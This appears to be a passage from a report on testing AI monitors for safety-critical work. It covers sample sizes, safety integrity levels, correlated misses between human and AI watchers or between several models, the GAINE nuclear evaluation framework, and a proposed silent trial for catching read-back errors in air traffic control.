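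Tool failures had little effect on most agents. Rewording the instructions had a larger effect, and agents kept between 76% and 96% of their original accuracy. Overall reliability improved only slightly over the two years, and on the research questions GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the overall score because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%.

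Neither set of tasks involves keeping watch, and models released since mid-2026 may be more reliable. But the same measures would suit an AI monitor, and few of the comparisons with people have reported similar ones.

### How many targets a test needs

If a monitor misses a share m of targets, the chance that it misses none of n targets is (1 − m)ⁿ. Suppose a test produces no misses. The highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result is the one that would produce it 5% of the time:

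(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m ≈ 3/n

If a monitor catches all n targets in a test, testers can be 95% confident that its true miss rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To show with the same confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 0.1% of targets, testers therefore need about 3,000 targets and no misses. If targets make up 0.5% of cases, testers need about 600,000 cases.

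Most tests of language models are far smaller. A perfect score on the 57 wrong-drug texts in the MEDEC test would show only that the miss rate was below about 5%. A perfect score on the 87 real read-back errors in the Icelandic air traffic recordings would lower that limit to 3.4%. The English breast screening study included 8,761 cancers found at screening, but 46 centres needed a year to collect them.

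A single miss raises the number of targets needed from 3,000 to about 4,700, and two misses raise it to about 6,300. Even a good monitor, with a true miss rate of 0.05%, half the permitted limit, has a 78% chance of failing the 3,000-target test by missing at least one target. Passing reliably requires either a much better monitor or a much larger test.

Testers can reach these numbers sooner by planting targets, though planted errors are often easier to find than real ones. They can also use recordings, which software can process much faster than real time. Establishing the right answers is harder. If reviewers examine only the cases that a person or a model flagged, they won't count the targets that both missed.

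### What safety standards demand

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sets four "safety integrity levels". For equipment that rarely has to act, such as an emergency shutdown system, each level limits how often the equipment may fail when needed. The table also shows how large a test would have to be to show that a monitor meets each limit, if each target counts as one occasion when the monitor is needed.

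| Level | Permitted failures | Targets needed, with no misses | Cases, if 0.5% are targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 1 in 10 | 30 | 6,000 |
| 2 | Under 1 in 100 | 300 | 60,000 |
| 3 | Under 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 600,000 |
| 4 | Under 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 6 million |

Rabanser and colleagues quote 1 in 100,000 for level 4, the strict end of that level's range. They also report that aviation authorities aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Showing that this target is met by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft.

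Engineers therefore do not rely on testing alone. IEC 61508 also requires evidence about how a system was designed and how well it detects its own faults. Engineers can estimate a shutdown valve's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. Nobody can yet do this for a language model, so the case for its reliability has to depend more on test results.

People would not meet these limits either. Even at the start of a watch, observers in the early laboratory experiments missed too many targets to meet level 1. An AI monitor could therefore be better than a person and still not reliable enough to protect a reactor by itself.

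Safety engineers reach very low failure rates by combining protections. If three devices each fail once in 1,000 uses and their failures are independent, all three will fail together once in a billion uses.

### Two watchers and shared misses

When two watchers miss the same target because they have the same weakness, the result is a shared miss. If each watcher misses a share m of targets and their misses have a correlation of r, the share that both miss is

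m² + r × m(1 − m)

The correlation is 0 if their misses are independent and 1 if they always miss the same targets.

| Correlation | Both miss, if each misses 10% | Both miss, if each misses 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.0001% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.01% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.05% |
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% |

Correlation between two watchers' misses reduces the benefit of adding the second watcher most when both are very good. At a correlation of 0.3, a second watcher with a miss rate of 0.1% catches about 70% of what the first one misses. If their misses were independent, it would catch 99.9%.

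*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a 1980s experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 independently written versions of a program. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. The usual explanation is that some inputs are hard for everyone.

Some cancers are hard for both people and AI to detect. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* reports on 454 cancers in women who had already had cancer in the other breast. Radiologists missed 211 of them on the mammogram, and AI software missed 183. They missed the same 145 cancers, compared with about 85 expected if their misses had been independent (a correlation of 0.54). Some of these tumours may have been invisible on a mammogram, and no second reader of the same image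 could have found those. The software still caught 66 cancers that the radiologists missed, and the radiologists caught 38 that the software missed.

*The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* found a similar overlap in errors. AI failed to locate only 13 tumours, but human readers had a median error rate of 62.6% on those same tumours. However, AI and people also miss different cancers. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers that only one of the two had caught. Those missed by AI had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those missed by people.

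Finding different targets helps only if someone acts on both sets of alerts. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, AI read the mammograms first and a person read them second. The second readers missed 45 cancers. The AI had also missed 32 of these. It had flagged the other 13, but the readers dismissed its alerts.

Two watchers can also lose their independence by seeing each other's answers. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which a language model listed possible diagnoses. When it answered after the clinician, it repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with 3% when it answered first. They too recommend that clinicians judge first, and they want an independent second clinician to settle disagreements.

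They also propose that before adopting a model, every hospital use its own cases to count how often the model and clinicians are both wrong. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, clinicians are wrong in 9.5% and the model in 7.5%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases. In the audit, both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice as many, although the correlation between the errors is only 0.1. The hospital might set a limit of 1.2 times the rate expected from independent errors. But shared errors are so rare that even a pair with independent errors would convincingly meet that limit in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits with 20,000.

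### Using one model to check another

Language models' answers resemble each other's more than they resemble people's. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, asked 136 people and four models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, to tell real photographs of damaged goods and similar evidence from AI-generated ones. Correct answers correlated at 0.26 to 0.34 between a model and people, and at 0.66 to 0.84 between two models.

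All four models missed the same 38.8% of the fakes. The researchers calculate that four independent models with the same average hit rate would all have missed only 9.9%. Much of the difference arises because images from some generators were hard for every model to detect. If each model had kept its own hit rate for each generator but the models had otherwise been independent, all four would have missed about 29%. A plant could face the same problem if one type of fault is hard for every model it might buy.

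Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared them with the majority view of 100 people. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The number of independent votes that k models are worth is

k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

which gives 2.2 for the nine models. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise it above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independence would predict less than one. Some of these items are open to interpretation, so "wrong" may mean only that the models disagreed with most people.

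Better models do not solve the problem of shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

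A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly by majority vote, while the best model alone answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so raising an alarm whenever any monitor objects might catch more errors, but it would also add false alarms. If each of 15 monitors independently flagged 1% of harmless cases, together they would flag about 14%.

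A second model is better than having a model check itself. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that, on all seven tests, choosing the answer that different models agreed on beat having the original model judge its own answers. A check from outside a group of models can also help, but mainly when the models are closely divided. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026), researchers replaced one of seven models' votes with an outside check. Accuracy rose by more than ten percentage points on votes that had split four to three, and did not change where five or more models agreed. Only 199 of the group's 569 errors came from four-to-three votes, so a plant that sought an outside check only when its models disagreed that closely would leave most of their errors unchecked.

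A second language model is worth having, but a safety case should not count it as independent protection. A physics-based check, or a person who has not seen the model's answer, is more likely to catch what the model misses.

### A framework for nuclear plants

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)* (Boring, Spielman and colleagues, 2026) describes a guide published by Idaho National Laboratory for choosing tests for language models in the nuclear industry. The guide adapts an earlier one for evaluating control rooms.

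GAINE divides a model's life into four phases: preparing the data, developing the model, deploying it, and monitoring it in use. Each phase has three types of evaluation. Verification checks that developers built the system correctly, validation checks that it does its job, and benchmarking compares it with other systems or earlier versions. Each type has an automated form and a human one, which gives 24 kinds of test. For a model that reads a plant's log, automated validation before deployment might measure hits and false alarms on old logs, while human validation would have operators try the model in their normal work.

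The human tests are included because automated scores can mislead. When the laboratory evaluated small models that search nuclear documents, good automated scores did not always go with good results for users. Boring and colleagues also call for "operational equivalence testing" when a model takes over work from people. An AI monitor would need such testing, but they do not specify how to run it, how many targets it requires or what result is good enough.

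GAINE also lets developers match the amount of testing to the risk, so a well-established model might need only a few tests after a minor update. This saves work, but someone has to know the update is minor. The change from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, for example, more than halved the model's score for retrieving details from very long texts.

### A fair trial against people

Catching read-back errors in air traffic control would be a practical first trial for an AI monitor, because the errors are rare but not extremely rare and controllers' radio traffic can be recorded. In the Kansas City recordings, pilots read back 0.77% of instructions incorrectly, and controllers gave about 117 instructions an hour.

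Controllers would do their normal work while the software monitored the same radio traffic and stored its alerts without showing them. Testing both on the same traffic makes the comparison fair and the trial smaller. If controllers miss 20% of errors and the software misses 15%, researchers using separate traffic would need about 900 errors for each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If both are tested on the same traffic and the correlation between the two sets of misses is 0.3, researchers would need about 640 errors, which they would find in roughly 83,000 instructions, or 710 hours of traffic.

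The researchers should not add errors or select busy periods, because the frequency of errors affects both the share of errors that people catch and the share of alerts that are real. They should record full shifts, including nights, and report results for each hour, so that they can tell whether controllers become less vigilant during a shift and whether the software gets worse as its context fills up.

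The controllers and the software need the same information. The software should receive any radar and flight plan data that controllers can see, and controllers should be able to replay an unclear message if the software can. Controllers would take their usual breaks, with colleagues covering for them. The software could restart or clear its context on the schedule planned for real use, but any error that occurred while it was down would count as a miss unless a backup caught it.

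Independent reviewers would then listen to all the recordings, not just the flagged exchanges, without knowing how the controllers or the software had responded. They would also grade how dangerous each error was, since controllers may let harmless slips pass on purpose. Amoei and colleagues recommend setting a separate, stricter limit in advance for errors that could cause serious harm, so that catching trivial errors cannot make up for missing serious ones.

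An alert should count as a hit only if it arrives in time for the controller to correct the pilot. The researchers should count false alarms per hour and compare hit rates at the same false-alarm rate. They should run the software several times on the same recordings to measure its consistency and check whether it is less confident about the exchanges it gets wrong. Counting the errors that both the software and the controllers missed would show how much the software could add to the controllers' own checks.

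If the software did well in the silent stage, controllers would see its alerts on randomly chosen shifts in a second stage. The silent stage cannot show how the alerts would affect controllers, who might ignore good ones or, through automation bias, listen less carefully themselves.

The results would apply only to the version tested. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence may no longer be valid when the model, its instructions or its tools change. Retesting would take little work once the reviewers had marked the recordings, because the new version could process them without controllers taking part. The researchers should keep some recordings secret so that developers cannot tune the software to them, and should add new recordings as traffic changes.

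Kellogg and colleagues warn that a supplier can change a model without its users knowing, so an air traffic service may not know that it needs to retest. The service should therefore also run a fixed set of recordings through the software regularly and investigate any change in the results. Rare errors may still be too scattered to notice. Kellogg and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses one model for three kinds of summary. Each kind occasionally leaves something out, and staff must pool the error reports from all three to see that the omissions happen when the input exceeds a certain length.
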